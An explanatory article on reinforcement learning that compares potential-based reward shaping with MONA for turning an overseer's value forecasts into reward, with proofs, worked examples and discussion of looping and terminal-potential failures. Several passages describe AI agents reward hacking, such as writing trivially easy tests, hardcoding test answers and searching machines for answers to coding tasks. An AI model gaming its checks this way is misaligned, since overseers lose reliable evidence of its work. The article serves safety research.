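# Overseer value forecasts as step rewards and as potential-based reward shaping

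## Two ways to use an overseer's forecast in training

Reinforcement learning trains an agent, a program that acts step by step, through trial and error. The agent receives a numerical reward for its actions, and the training procedure makes the actions that led to higher reward more likely. Many set-ups also include an *overseer* (a person, an AI model or some other process) that judges the agent's actions during training. The overseer can also predict how much an action will help with the rest of the task, and the designer can turn that prediction into reward.

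Designers can use an overseer's forecast in training in two main ways, which can produce very different agents from the same forecast. *Potential-based reward shaping*, the older method, rewards the agent for each change in the forecast as it moves from one state of the task to the next, and trains it on the rewards of the whole episode. *Myopic optimization with non-myopic approval* (MONA), which Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) introduced, includes the forecast in each action's reward and trains the action on that reward alone.

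### States, rewards and values

One of the tasks in *MONA* has only two steps. The agent, a language model, receives a short Python problem in plain English, such as deciding whether a triangle with given sides is isosceles. It first writes ten test cases, each with an input and the expected output, and then writes the program. A separate language model grades the tests from 0 to 1 for validity and correctness, and this grade counts a tenth as much as the reward for the code. The reward for the code is the fraction of the agent's own tests that it passes, minus 0.002 per character.

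A *state* is the situation the agent acts in, at first the problem alone and later the problem together with the tests. An *action* is the agent's response to a state, here a whole block of text. The agent's *policy*, π, gives the probability of each action in each state. An *episode* is one run from the problem to the finished program. The *base reward*, r, is the task's own reward at each step, before any forecast is added.

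Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, gives the standard definitions for the rest. The *return* from step t is the sum of the rewards from that step to the end of the episode, with later rewards weighted by powers of a *discount factor* γ between 0 and 1:

$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots = r_t + \gamma G_{t+1}$$

With γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 received after 15 steps counts for about 0.86. With γ = 1, all rewards count equally, which is fine for a short task like this one. With γ = 0, only the immediate reward counts, and Murphy calls such an agent completely "myopic". The right-hand form of the equation shows how a reward at the end of an episode can reinforce an action at the beginning, and everything that follows depends on this.

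Three quantities describe how good things look for an agent that follows policy π:

$$V^\pi(s) = \mathbb{E}_\pi[G_t \mid s_t = s]$$

$$Q^\pi(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_\pi[G_t \mid s_t = s,\ a_t = a]$$

$$A^\pi(s,a) = Q^\pi(s,a) - V^\pi(s)$$

The value of a state, V, is the return the agent can expect from there on. The value of an action, Q, is the expected return if the agent takes action a now and follows π afterwards. The *advantage*, A, is Q minus V, so it measures how much better the action is than the policy's average choice in the same state. *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025) defines V and Q the same way for tasks with a fixed number of steps, and sets every value after the last step to zero.

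As an invented example, take γ = 1 and ignore the length penalty. Suppose the agent can write either thorough tests or very easy ones, and the grader gives both its full reward of 0.1. Suppose the agent's current code passes 60% of the thorough tests and all of the easy ones. Then Q is 0.1 + 0.6 = 0.7 for thorough tests and 0.1 + 1 = 1.1 for easy ones. If the policy picks each kind half of the time, V is 0.9. The advantage is then −0.2 for thorough tests and +0.2 for easy ones, so training on the full return will push this agent towards easy tests.

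A policy is *optimal* if no other policy has a higher value in any state. A task may have several optimal policies, but they all share the same values, written V\* and Q\*, and in every state each of them picks an action with the highest Q\*. In the example, better coding skills would not make the thorough tests the better choice. Even for an agent that could pass all of them, the thorough tests would only tie with the easy tests at 1.1. Once the length penalty is restored, the easy tests score higher again because a very short program can pass them.

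### Reward hacks of one step and of several

An optimal policy is therefore optimal only for the reward as written, and it need not produce working programs. Farquhar and colleagues define *reward hacking* as an agent scoring highly in a way that the designer would not want if they understood it. They divide these hacks into two kinds.

A *single-step reward hack* is one undesired action that immediately earns a high reward. A *multi-step reward hack* is an undesired strategy that earns a high return over several steps, where at least two of the steps are jointly necessary for that return and neither is sufficient alone.

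The easy tests are an example of the multi-step kind. Suppose the agent writes ten tests that all use isosceles triangles, and then a one-line program that always answers "True". The grader accepts the tests because each one is valid and correct, and nobody asked it to check coverage. The tests earn little reward by themselves, and the program would fail a varied set of tests, but together they earn nearly all the reward available for the task.

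The same task allows a single-step hack. On its second turn, the agent can read the ten tests and write a program that recognizes each test input and returns the listed answer without solving the problem. This works however thorough the tests are. Farquhar, Lindner and Shah report in *MONA*, a blog post with the same short title as the paper, that their agent did this in some cases with one big if-else statement. It was not the best strategy under their final reward, because the length penalty lowered the reward for such long programs.

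Whether a hack is single-step or multi-step depends on what counts as a step. In the paper, a step ends when the agent gets a reward or a response from the environment that it could use in choosing its next action. If the agent wrote the tests and the program together and received one reward for both, writing easy tests would become a single-step hack.

The blog post's case for the distinction rests on two assumptions, that people can judge single actions more easily than long sequences of them, and that single-step hacks do less damage. A single action leaves the agent fewer ways to undermine its own evaluation. Over many steps, early actions can tamper with the checks on later ones, or lead to situations so unfamiliar that nobody knows which actions would be good. This seems right for a step as small as ten test cases, but it is much less obvious for a step that takes a month. The paper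 acknowledges this, presents the point as a pragmatic argument, and recommends that designers shrink the steps until they can evaluate each one accurately.

### Why reward a prediction

A designer could reward an agent only for results, without using forecasts. Much of the training of coding agents works this way, with the agent rewarded if a hidden set of tests passes. *The spectrum* (2022), an essay from the non-profit research organization Ought, identifies two problems with this approach. Outcomes are often unavailable for long tasks, and where they are available, an agent can game the measure.

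Nobody can train an adviser on thirty-year forecasts by waiting thirty years to check each one. But even an outcome that arrives the same day may carry little information about the individual actions behind it. Researchers call this problem credit assignment, and *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026) surveys methods for addressing it. Episodes for language-model agents typically last from 10 to more than 100 turns, with one reward at the end. In one software-engineering set-up, the average was about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens (the word fragments that a language model reads and writes). If one wrong tool call on turn 3 makes an episode fail, the simplest training methods penalize the dozens of good actions exactly as much as the bad one. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) found the same pattern across 1,547 papers on long tasks. A single pass-or-fail signal becomes less informative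 as the task gets longer, and researchers respond by building signals for the individual steps. An overseer's forecast is one such signal.

Gaming has also been observed in practice. In *Coding or Cheating?*, Gui (2026) found that nearly every frontier model in the study searched the machine for the answers to hard programming tasks instead of working them out. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning on coding tasks produced reward hacking in all four models. Telling the models not to do it delayed the behaviour and made it rarer, but did not prevent it.

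Ought describes two ways to train an AI business adviser. The first trains it on how its decisions turned out, which favours actions that look good in hindsight. The second trains it on how a human supervisor, using AI tools to evaluate carefully, judges each decision before anyone acts on it. Under the second method, a trick that inflates the measured results is rewarded only if the supervisor expected it to help.

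The overseer's forecast may be wrong, and the agent still gains by making its action look more promising than it is. The overseer may also consider only part of what matters. Farquhar and colleagues regard the grade for the test cases as a forecast of this sort, because tests are useful only for the code that comes later, but the grader ignores coverage, and the hack exploits that omission.

### Two choices for the designer

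The *value forecast* Φ(s) is the overseer's prediction of how much reward or success will follow from state s. If an overseer could perfectly predict what the best possible agent would achieve from each state, its forecast would equal V\*, but real overseers are less accurate.

Suppose two designers have the same task, the same base reward and the same overseer's forecast, Φ. The first adds γΦ(next state) − Φ(current state) to the reward at every step and trains the agent to maximize reward over the whole episode. This leaves the set of optimal policies unchanged, even if Φ is wildly inaccurate. The second adds only Φ(next state) and trains each action on the reward for that step alone. Only the forecast then accounts for an action's later consequences, so what the agent learns depends on the immediate base reward and the forecast. If the forecast is wrong, the agent learns the wrong behaviour.

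Part of the difficulty is that the designers changed two design decisions at once. The first is the *form of the addition*, meaning whether the designer subtracts the forecast for the current state. The second is the *optimization horizon*, k, which is the number of successive step rewards that count when training reinforces an action. *Full-horizon optimization* counts every later reward in the episode, while *myopic optimization* sets k = 1, so no later reward can reinforce an earlier action.

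To explain what the horizon does, the blog post by Farquhar and colleagues distinguishes two kinds of foresight. An agent can acquire "foresight-via-optimization" when training passes later rewards back to the actions that made them possible, and "foresight-via-reward" when whoever sets the reward gives more reward to actions that seem useful for the future. Murphy gives a small example that shows how an agent with neither would behave. Three cells sit in a row with an exit at each end, and leaving through one of the exits earns a reward of 1. With γ = 0, only the last step through the rewarded exit has any value. In the other two cells, every action is worth zero, so the agent has no basis for choosing. An overseer's forecast could supply the missing direction, since anyone looking at the row can see which way to go.

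An *approval reward* is the overseer's forecast of an action's future usefulness, given as part of that action's own reward. In the follow-up study *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, Heath (2026) treats the short horizon and the approval as separate components of MONA and argues that neither is sufficient alone. A short-sighted agent can still stumble on a hack that earns immediate reward, and an agent that plans many steps ahead can learn to influence the approval it will receive later.

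The table sets out the two choices. Each cell gives the total that reinforces the action at step t.

| Form of the addition | Full-horizon optimization | Myopic optimization (k = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Difference between states | $\sum_{j \ge 0} \gamma^j \left[ r_{t+j} + \gamma\Phi(s_{t+j+1}) - \Phi(s_{t+j}) \right]$ (potential-based shaping in its usual setting) | $r_t + \gamma\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)$ |
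| Plain addition, with no subtraction | $\sum_{j \ge 0} \gamma^j \left[ r_{t+j} + \gamma\Phi(s_{t+j+1}) \right]$ | $r_t + \gamma\Phi(s_{t+1})$ (MONA, with the forecast as approval reward) |

For horizons between one step and the whole episode, the sum stops after k terms, which places them between the two columns. Setting k = 1 removes the later rewards just as γ = 0 would, and Farquhar and colleagues treat the two as equivalent. The γ that multiplies a forecast inside the brackets keeps the task's ordinary value in both columns, because setting it to 0 as well would remove that forecast from the myopic agent's reward.

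## Adding the forecast as a difference between states

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, asked which extra rewards a designer can add to a task without changing its optimal policies. Earlier attempts had gone wrong in instructive ways. One simulated cyclist, for example, earned bonuses for riding towards its goal and learned to ride in circles. Their solution gives every state s a number Φ(s), its *potential*, and adds this reward whenever the agent moves from s to a next state s′:

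$$F(s,s') = \gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

The potential can be any bounded function of the state, including an overseer's value forecast. The idea predates its use in machine learning. According to the lecture notes *Reward Shaping* (last updated in 2025), Porteus established a similar result in 1975 and called it the transformation method.

### Why the forecasts cancel

Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, writes out what happens to the return. Suppose the agent starts in state s₀ and takes n steps. Its shaped return is

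$$\sum_{i=0}^{n-1}\gamma^i\left[r_i+\gamma\Phi(s_{i+1})-\Phi(s_i)\right]$$

Splitting this into three sums gives

$$\sum_{i=0}^{n-1}\gamma^i r_i+\sum_{i=0}^{n-1}\gamma^{i+1}\Phi(s_{i+1})-\sum_{i=0}^{n-1}\gamma^i\Phi(s_i)$$

The middle sum has the same form as the last one, but is one step ahead. Renumbering it makes this visible:

$$\sum_{i=0}^{n-1}\gamma^i r_i+\sum_{i=1}^{n}\gamma^{i}\Phi(s_{i})-\sum_{i=0}^{n-1}\gamma^i\Phi(s_i)$$

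Every forecast from i = 1 to i = n − 1 now appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. What remains is

$$\text{shaped return} = \text{base return} + \gamma^n\Phi(s_n)-\Phi(s_0)$$

The derivation makes no assumption about the accuracy of Φ or about how the agent chooses its actions. The term −Φ(s₀) is the same whatever the agent does, because the agent is already in s₀ when it starts. If the episode ends at step n and the potential of the final state is zero, the other term disappears too. In a task that never ends, it shrinks to nothing as n grows, provided γ is below 1. (If training counts only the first few steps of an episode, the term stays, and the forecast can then change what the agent learns.)

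### A refund for every forecast

The shaping reward adds γΦ(s′) when the agent arrives in s′ and subtracts Φ(s′) when it leaves one step later. The return discounts the subtraction by an extra factor of γ, so the two terms cancel.

In the test-writing example, γ was 1, and the expected return was 0.7 for thorough tests and 1.1 for easy ones. Suppose the overseer now recognizes that the easy tests are inadequate. It forecasts 0.8 for the problem alone, 0.9 after the agent writes thorough tests, and 0 after the agent writes easy ones. The shaped rewards are then as follows.

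| Step | Thorough tests | Easy tests |
|---|---|---|
| Writing the tests | 0.1 + 0.9 − 0.8 = 0.2 | 0.1 + 0 − 0.8 = −0.7 |
| Writing the program | 0.6 + 0 − 0.9 = −0.3 | 1 + 0 − 0 = 1 |
| Total | −0.1 | 0.3 |

The easy tests look much worse on the first step, but over the whole episode they still come out ahead by 0.4, the same margin as without any forecast. Multiplying every forecast by a thousand would make them look far worse on the first step without changing that margin.

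A hack that is optimal before shaping is therefore still optimal after it, however strongly the overseer objects. Shaping is designed for cases where the base reward is correct and the forecast may be wrong, so it prevents the overseer's mistakes from changing which policy is optimal. For the same reason, the forecast can't correct the optimal policy when the base reward is wrong.

Bahrpeyma (2026) points out in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* that some steps of a loop may earn positive shaping rewards. But the refund also prevents the agent from raising its total by repeating the loop.

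### The proof for values

The sum above follows one run of the task. The usual proof of the theorem uses expected values instead, so it covers tasks in which the same action can have different results. Klassen (2016) gives this proof in a few lines in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, a set of slides on the 1999 paper.

It starts from the *Bellman equation*, which defines the value of an action through the best value available in the next state:

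$$Q^*(s,a)=\mathbb{E}_{s'}\left[r+\gamma\max_{a'}Q^*(s',a')\right]$$

Subtract Φ(s) from both sides. Then, inside the brackets, add γΦ(s′) and subtract it again. The subtracted copy can go inside the maximum, because it is the same for every action a′:

$$Q^*(s,a)-\Phi(s)=\mathbb{E}_{s'}\left[r+\gamma\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)+\gamma\max_{a'}\big(Q^*(s',a')-\Phi(s')\big)\right]$$

Now write Q̂(s,a) for Q\*(s,a) − Φ(s). The equation becomes

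$$\hat Q(s,a)=\mathbb{E}_{s'}\left[r+F(s,s')+\gamma\max_{a'}\hat Q(s',a')\right]$$

This is the Bellman equation of the shaped task, with r + F as its reward. Under the usual conditions only one function satisfies it, so Q̂ must be the optimal value function of the shaped task. Taking the best action on each side gives the matching result for states:

$$Q^*_{\text{shaped}}(s,a)=Q^*(s,a)-\Phi(s),\qquad V^*_{\text{shaped}}(s)=V^*(s)-\Phi(s)$$

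All the actions available in a state lose the same amount, so their ranking does not change and the best action stays the best.

Klassen adds that both identities hold for any policy π, optimal or not. The two subtractions therefore cancel, leaving the advantage unchanged. In the example, an agent that picks each kind of test half the time still has an advantage of +0.2 for the easy tests. A nearly optimal policy also stays within the same margin of optimal.

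Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023) proved in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* that potential-based shaping also preserves two standard kinds of randomized policy. One takes each action with a probability that rises with its optimal advantage. The other maximizes reward plus a bonus for varying its actions.

### Whether other rewards are safe

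The 1999 paper also contains a partial converse. Any other change to the reward, apart from multiplying all rewards by a positive number, "may yield suboptimal policies unless further assumptions are made" about the task. The proof relied on an assumption about the transition dynamics, the rules by which actions lead from one state to another. According to *Reward Shaping*, Jenner and colleagues later proved a similar result under weaker assumptions.

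Readers sometimes take the converse to mean that only potential-based rewards can be safe. As Bahrpeyma notes, it is weaker than that: no other form is safe for every possible set of transition dynamics. A designer who knows the environment has more freedom, and Skalse and colleagues worked out how much. A new reward R₂ keeps the optimal policies of a known task if and only if some function Ψ satisfies

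$$\mathbb{E}_{s'}\left[R_2(s,a,s')+\gamma\Psi(s')\right]\le\Psi(s)$$

for every state and action, with equality for the actions that were already optimal and for no others. Ψ is the value function of the task under the new reward. For instance, a designer could pay 1 for every action that was already optimal and 0 for every other action. With γ below 1, setting Ψ to 1/(1 − γ) everywhere satisfies the condition. But a designer who could do this would already have solved the task. The potential-based form is useful because it needs no such knowledge.

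Forbes, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping*, tried to use some of this extra room in Montezuma's Revenge, a video game with such rare rewards that agents usually need a bonus for exploring. Three earlier methods could turn an exploration bonus into a form that preserves the optimal policies, but none of them beat an agent that received the unmodified bonus. The new method uses the agent's own value estimates and corrects the bonus only where it would change which action is best. It beat the unmodified bonus, though its guarantee of preserving optimal policies assumes that training settles on a stable policy.

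None of this helps if the base reward is misspecified, because the wider class of rewards preserves the optimal policies of the reward as written, including any that exploit its flaws.

### Zero potential at the end of the episode

Shaping subtracts a state's potential when the agent leaves that state. The agent never leaves the final state of an episode, so any potential there stays in its total reward. Grześ gives an example with two possible endings. One has a base reward of 0 and a potential of 1000, and the other has a base reward of 100 and a potential of 10. Ignoring the starting potential, which is the same for both, the shaped rewards are 1000γ and 100 + 10γ. For any γ above 10/99, or about 0.1, the agent learns to prefer the ending with a base reward of 0.

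When the potential is an overseer's forecast, leaving it nonzero at the end of the task rewards the agent for a final state that looks good to the overseer. This is an easy mistake to make because a forecast of the reward *still to come* should be zero once the task is over, but a model that rates how promising the work looks will probably give its highest scores to finished work. The designer has to set the final potential to zero by hand. Bahrpeyma makes the same point about any potential learned from data.

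Dropping the shaping reward on the last step, which Grześ himself had once proposed, only moves the problem back by one step. The forecast for the second-to-last state is then never subtracted, so it stays in the agent's total reward in place of the forecast for the last state.

Müller and Kudenko (2025) stress in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* that the rule also applies when a time limit cuts an episode off. The harm from breaking it depends on discounting. *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance* (2026) considers a navigation task with a limit of 324 steps. With γ = 0.99, the amount left over at the limit is at most about 4% of the largest potential. The agent keeps the whole final forecast when γ = 1, which is common for language-model agents.

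Canonaco, Ardon and colleagues (2024), in *On the Sample Efficiency of Abstractions and Potential-Based Reward Shaping*, calculated how long an episode must be for the leftover final potential not to matter. Their bound depends on the gap in value between the best policy and the second-best one. Suppose γ is 0.99, the potential lies between 0 and 1, the reward per step is at most 0.01, and the gap is 0.1. The episode then needs about 300 steps, or more if the gap is smaller. Setting the final potential to zero takes no extra effort and works for episodes of any length.

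### The same discount factor in both places

Skalse and colleagues define potential-based shaping relative to a given discount factor, and *Agentic In-Context Learning* (2026) states the condition outright: the factor in the shaping term must match the factor in the return. To see why, let the shaping term use γ_F while the return uses γ. Repeating the earlier derivation leaves an extra sum:

$$\gamma^n\Phi(s_n)-\Phi(s_0)+(\gamma_F-\gamma)\sum_{i=0}^{n-1}\gamma^i\Phi(s_{i+1})$$

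The extra sum includes the forecast for every state the agent visits, so it depends on what the agent does. The sum is zero for every possible forecast only if the two factors are equal.

Even a small mismatch between the discount factors of the shaping term and the return can matter. *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance* works out a case in which the shaping term uses 0.99 but the rewards are added up without discounting. The potential is minus the scaled distance to the goal, so each visited state adds a bonus of 1% of its distance. Over 324 steps, the bonuses can add up to 3.24 times the largest distance. An agent that maximized this total would gain something from staying far from the goal. Myopic training is the extreme case of this mismatch because the return's discount factor is 0.

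### Forecasts that depend on actions, time or history

So far Φ has been a fixed function of the state. Overseers' forecasts often don't fit this form, because overseers may judge actions directly, change their forecasts during training, or consider the whole history of the episode.

Wiewiora and two co-authors extended the method in 2003 to potentials of the form Φ(s,a). By the same algebra, shaping then lowers each Q-value by Φ(s,a), which can change the ranking of actions because Φ(s,a) differs between them. To recover the original ranking, the agent has to add Φ(s,a) back whenever it chooses an action. Language-model agents can often avoid this problem. If the state is the full transcript, the agent's reply becomes part of the next state, so the overseer can judge the reply through Φ(s′).

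**Time.** Devlin and Kudenko showed in 2012 that the potential may change during training if the shaping term keeps track of the changes:

$$F_t=\gamma\Phi_{t+1}(s')-\Phi_t(s)$$

The forecast subtracted when the agent leaves a state must equal the forecast added when it entered. If an overseer adds 0.9 on entry and subtracts only 0.5 on departure, the agent gains an extra 0.4 in reward. Bahrpeyma describes how this can happen by accident in systems that store and reuse old experience. If the system updates the forecast for the next state but keeps the old forecast for the current state, the terms no longer cancel. Recomputing both with the current forecast restores the potential-based form, but each later revision of the forecast then slightly changes the agent's task.

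A forecast that depends on the agent itself is a harder case. *Length Value Model* (2026) proposes a potential that predicts how much more text a language model will write. This prediction depends on the model's current policy. According to the paper, the standard guarantee no longer applies directly if designers update the prediction while the policy is changing. Bahrpeyma explains that any guarantee would then concern a larger process that includes the learner's internal state, and would not carry over to the original task. The same caution applies to an overseer that designers retrain on the agent's latest behaviour.

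*Agentic In-Context Learning* uses potentials that depend on the episode's full history before the agent's next action. This history in effect serves as the state, and the forecasts cancel as before if the final potential is zero and the discount factors match.

Real training systems often meet these conditions only approximately. *TACO* (2026), a method for training agents that use tools, rewards the change in a score between two probes of the agent's state. This reward has the potential-based form with γ = 1, but the method also normalizes rewards across groups of attempts, which the theorem does not cover. The paper therefore uses the theorem to argue that the form of the reward is sound and claims no guarantee for the whole system.

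### A failed attempt to convert any advice

Many overseers would find it easier to say "do this" than to put a number on every state. In 2015 Harutyunyan and colleagues proposed a way to turn such advice into a potential. An expert gives a reward for each action, and the system learns a potential Φ(s,a) whose differences reproduce those rewards. The researchers claimed that the optimal policy would stay the same if the potential started at zero.

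*Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice* (Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues, 2020) identified the flaw in the original proof. Shaping lowers the Q-values by the current potential, but the proof used the initial potential, which is zero and soon changes. The method could not have worked, because once the system has learned its potential, the difference γΦ(s′,a′) − Φ(s,a) equals the expert's reward on average. The agent then receives the raw advice as ordinary reward, with nothing to cancel it.

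They tested this on a two-by-two grid. The agent earned 1 for reaching the goal, and a deliberately bad expert gave it 1 for each move away from the goal. Over 50 runs, the agent trained with the 2015 method failed to settle on the optimal policy, and more exploration did not help. A corrected version, which added the current potential back when choosing actions, did find the optimal policy, but with a *good* expert it learned more slowly than an agent without advice.

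Their own alternative lets the advice influence the agent's choice of actions directly, without changing the reward, and reduces that influence to zero before training ends. In their experiments, this sped up learning when the advice was good and still led to the optimal policy when it was bad. As with shaping, though, the agent would learn a hack if the base reward favoured one.

### What shaping changes during training

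If shaping leaves the optimal policies alone, its benefit has to come from the way the agent reaches them. Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, showed what the forecast does in Q-learning, a method in which the agent keeps a table of estimated Q-values and corrects one entry after each step:

$$Q(s,a)\leftarrow Q(s,a)+\alpha\left[r+\gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',a')-Q(s,a)\right]$$

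Here α sets the size of the correction. Wiewiora compared two learners that have the same experiences. Learner L starts with the table Q₀ and receives shaping rewards. Learner L′ receives no shaping rewards, but starts with Φ(s) already added to every entry of Q₀. Suppose that up to some point both tables have changed by the same amounts, Δ. The bracket for L is then

$$r+\gamma\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)+\gamma\max_{a'}\left[Q_0(s',a')+\Delta(s',a')\right]-Q_0(s,a)-\Delta(s,a)$$

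For L′ the forecasts come from the table instead of the reward, but collecting the terms gives the same expression. Both learners therefore make the same correction, and by induction they do so at every update. Their tables differ only by Φ(s), which is the same for all actions in a state. Any rule that chooses actions by comparing Q-values within a state, as nearly all common rules do, will therefore make the same choices for both learners.

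In Q-learning, then, the forecast is a first guess that later experience gradually replaces. A bad guess can slow learning. Wiewiora cites results for tasks in which the agent must find a goal. If the initial values are too low, the time needed to find it even once can grow exponentially with the size of the task. Optimistic values reduce this to polynomial time when actions have predictable results.

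The equivalence does not automatically carry over to neural networks, where changing one estimate also changes others. Canonaco and colleagues proved a related result for *policy gradient* methods, which adjust the probabilities of actions directly and are common in training language models. In these methods, shaping has the same effect as subtracting a *baseline*, a number that depends only on the state, from the return before each update. A baseline leaves the average update unchanged, but a good one makes individual updates less noisy.

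In their 1999 paper, Ng and colleagues tested shaping on a square grid with the start and goal in opposite corners. According to Klassen's slides, each step gave a reward of −1, γ was 1, and an attempted move succeeded with probability 0.8 and otherwise went in a random direction. An agent heading for the goal should therefore get about 0.8 squares closer to it per step. They used this to estimate the value of a square as minus its distance to the goal divided by 0.8, so a square 8 moves away had a potential of −10. They compared this potential with one half its size and with no shaping. In a harder version, the agent had to collect four numbered flags in order before going to the goal, and the potential rose with each flag collected. Klassen concludes that potential functions can help designers find useful shaping rewards in practice.

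Even a perfect forecast does not guarantee fast learning. Müller and Kudenko used the true optimal values as the potential on a 25-by-25 grid, which gave every optimal action a shaped reward of zero and every other action a negative one. Agents whose Q-values started at 1 or −1 failed to settle on a good policy within 100,000 training steps. An agent that starts at 1 has to try every action before it can recognize the best one, while an agent that starts at −1 can get stuck on whichever poor action it tries first. Agents that started at zero learned quickly but took a long time to become stable, and shifting their starting values by 0.01 fixed the delay.

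The refund can also mislead an agent early in training. *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance* gives an example with a pool of lava that ends the episode. The potential is minus the straight-line distance to the goal, scaled so that it equals −1 at the start. When the agent is halfway to the goal, its best step forward gives a shaping reward of at most 0.12. Stepping into the lava gives 0.5, because the potential jumps from −0.5 to the zero that the theorem requires at the end of an episode. Over a whole episode, dying and reaching the goal give the same discounted total shaping reward, so an optimal agent chooses between them by the base reward alone. But an agent that has not yet learned about later rewards may compare only the immediate ones, and the lava's is more than four times as large.

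*Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback* (2026), which takes its potential from a language model's judgements, calls the theorem "a fixed-point statement, not a convergence-rate statement". The theorem concerns which policies are optimal, not which policy a training run has reached when the designer stops it. A bad potential can slow learning by any amount, for instance by steering exploration away from the useful parts of a task.

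This matters when testing a shaped agent for hacks. In the test-writing example, writing easy tests gives a reward of −0.7 on the first step, and writing thorough tests gives 0.2. A Q-learning agent that has not yet discovered how well its programs score on easy tests will avoid them, and may look as if it has adopted the overseer's standards. With more exploration, it finds the reward of 1 on the second step and switches to easy tests. A policy gradient agent trained on full returns is delayed less, because the average update favours easy tests from the beginning.

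## Adding the forecast to every step without the subtraction

Leaving out the subtraction can look like a harmless simplification. The designer adds γΦ(next state) to every step reward and still trains the agent on the whole episode. The total that reinforces the action at step t is then

$$\sum_{j\ge 0}\gamma^j\left[r_{t+j}+\gamma\Phi(s_{t+j+1})\right]=G_t+\gamma\Phi(s_{t+1})+\gamma^2\Phi(s_{t+2})+\gamma^3\Phi(s_{t+3})+\dots$$

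Without the subtraction, the forecast for every state the agent visits stays in its total reward instead of cancelling, so the overseer's forecasts can change which policy is optimal.

In the test-writing example, adding the forecast seems to help. The overseer forecasts 0.9 after thorough tests and 0 after easy ones. Over the episode, the agent now earns 0.1 + 0.9 + 0.6 = 1.6 if it writes thorough tests and 0.1 + 0 + 1 = 1.1 if it writes easy ones, so it learns to write thorough tests.

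But suppose the agent can also spend extra turns tidying its tests, which changes nothing of substance. The overseer still forecasts 0.9 after each extra turn, so each adds another 0.9 to the agent's reward. An agent that tidies ten times before writing the program gets a total reward of 10.6, and the optimal policy is to keep tidying as long as the time limit allows.

### One reward counted many times

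The overseer's forecasts in this example are correct, since the work is just as promising after the tidying as before. The problem is adding them up, because they overlap.

Suppose the forecast is exactly right, so that Φ equals V for the policy the agent follows. Consider the base reward that the agent will earn m steps from now. It appears once in the ordinary return, with weight γᵐ. It also appears in the forecast for the state i steps ahead, with weight γᵐ⁻ⁱ, and the return multiplies that forecast by γⁱ, which gives γᵐ again. This happens for every i from 1 to m, so the expected total is

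$$\mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_{m\ge 0}(m+1)\,\gamma^m\, r_{t+m}\right]$$

With γ = 1, a reward ten steps away counts eleven times as much as the same reward now. With discounting, the weight starts to fall only for distant rewards. When γ = 0.99, the weight (m + 1)γᵐ of a reward m steps away rises until m is about 99, where it is 37 times the weight of an immediate reward. If the forecasts stay accurate, an agent that can collect a reward now or 99 steps later does far better by waiting.

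### The cyclist that rode in circles

The circling cyclist mentioned earlier comes from Randløv and Alstrøm's 1998 paper, *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*. Their agent received a bonus for driving towards the goal but no penalty for driving away, so it gained reward on every lap. According to the passage Klassen quotes, it rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point.

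Klassen reduces the problem to four positions in a row, with the goal beyond the last one. Every move has a reward of −1, reaching the goal gives 100, and there is no discounting. The designer adds 3 for each move towards the goal. A step forward now gives 2 and a step back gives −1, so each round trip gives 1. An agent that goes back and forth for long enough collects more reward than an agent that reaches the goal.

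If the potential rises by 3 from each position to the next, a step forward still gives a reward of 2, but a step back gives −4. Going back and forth therefore totals −2, as it did before the designer added anything. Without discounting, the shaping leaves the total reward for any loop unchanged, because the agent ends at the potential it started from and the differences sum to zero.

When the forecast is added to every step without the subtraction, an agent that goes around a loop collects the sum of the forecasts on every lap. If that sum is positive and exceeds the penalty for moving, the agent has an incentive never to finish. If the forecasts are negative, it has an incentive to end the episode quickly, even by failing. What the agent learns therefore depends on whether the overseer rates work from 0 to 1 or from −1 to 0, even though the overseer may mean the same thing by both scales.

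A designer can limit the damage by paying a bonus only once, for instance when the agent first reaches a milestone. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) notes that such a bonus can't accumulate but can still change which course of action the agent prefers.

Lidayan, Dennis and Russell (2025), in *BAMDP Shaping*, offer a more general repair. They consider exploration bonuses, which can backfire in similar ways. An agent rewarded for seeing unpredictable things may settle in front of a television that flips channels at random. They treat whatever measure the bonus uses as a potential and reward the agent for changes in it. The measure can depend on everything the agent has experienced during training. They prove that if the measure has an upper limit and never falls, the agent can't end up with a policy that gains shaped reward by giving up real reward. A count of the different states visited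 so far meets both conditions in a finite environment, and revisiting old states does not raise it.

### Which discount factor suits a human trainer

Some overseers give feedback by pressing a key for "good" or "bad" while the agent works. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, Knox and Stone studied how far ahead an agent should look when it maximizes reward from such an overseer in episodic tasks where it has to reach a goal.

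Knox and Stone suspected that long horizons would cause trouble because people praise more than they punish. Among 46 trainers from earlier experiments, 45 had given more positive reward than negative, including eight whose Tetris agents could not clear ten lines a game. With so much praise, at least one loop in the task is likely to earn a positive total, which they call the "positive circuits" problem.

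Their first experiment used feedback from 19 people who had trained an agent on mountain car, a task where a car must rock back and forth between two hills to reach the top of one. For each trainer, the researchers fitted a model that predicted the trainer's reward. New agents then learned from these fixed models for 4,000 episodes of at most 400 steps, with 15 discount factors between 0 and 1.

All 19 models led to the worst possible performance at γ = 1, and 18 did at γ = 0.99. Yet with every model, the agent collected more predicted human reward at γ = 1 than at γ = 0. The researchers watched agents trained on five of the models at γ = 1, and each went round in a loop.

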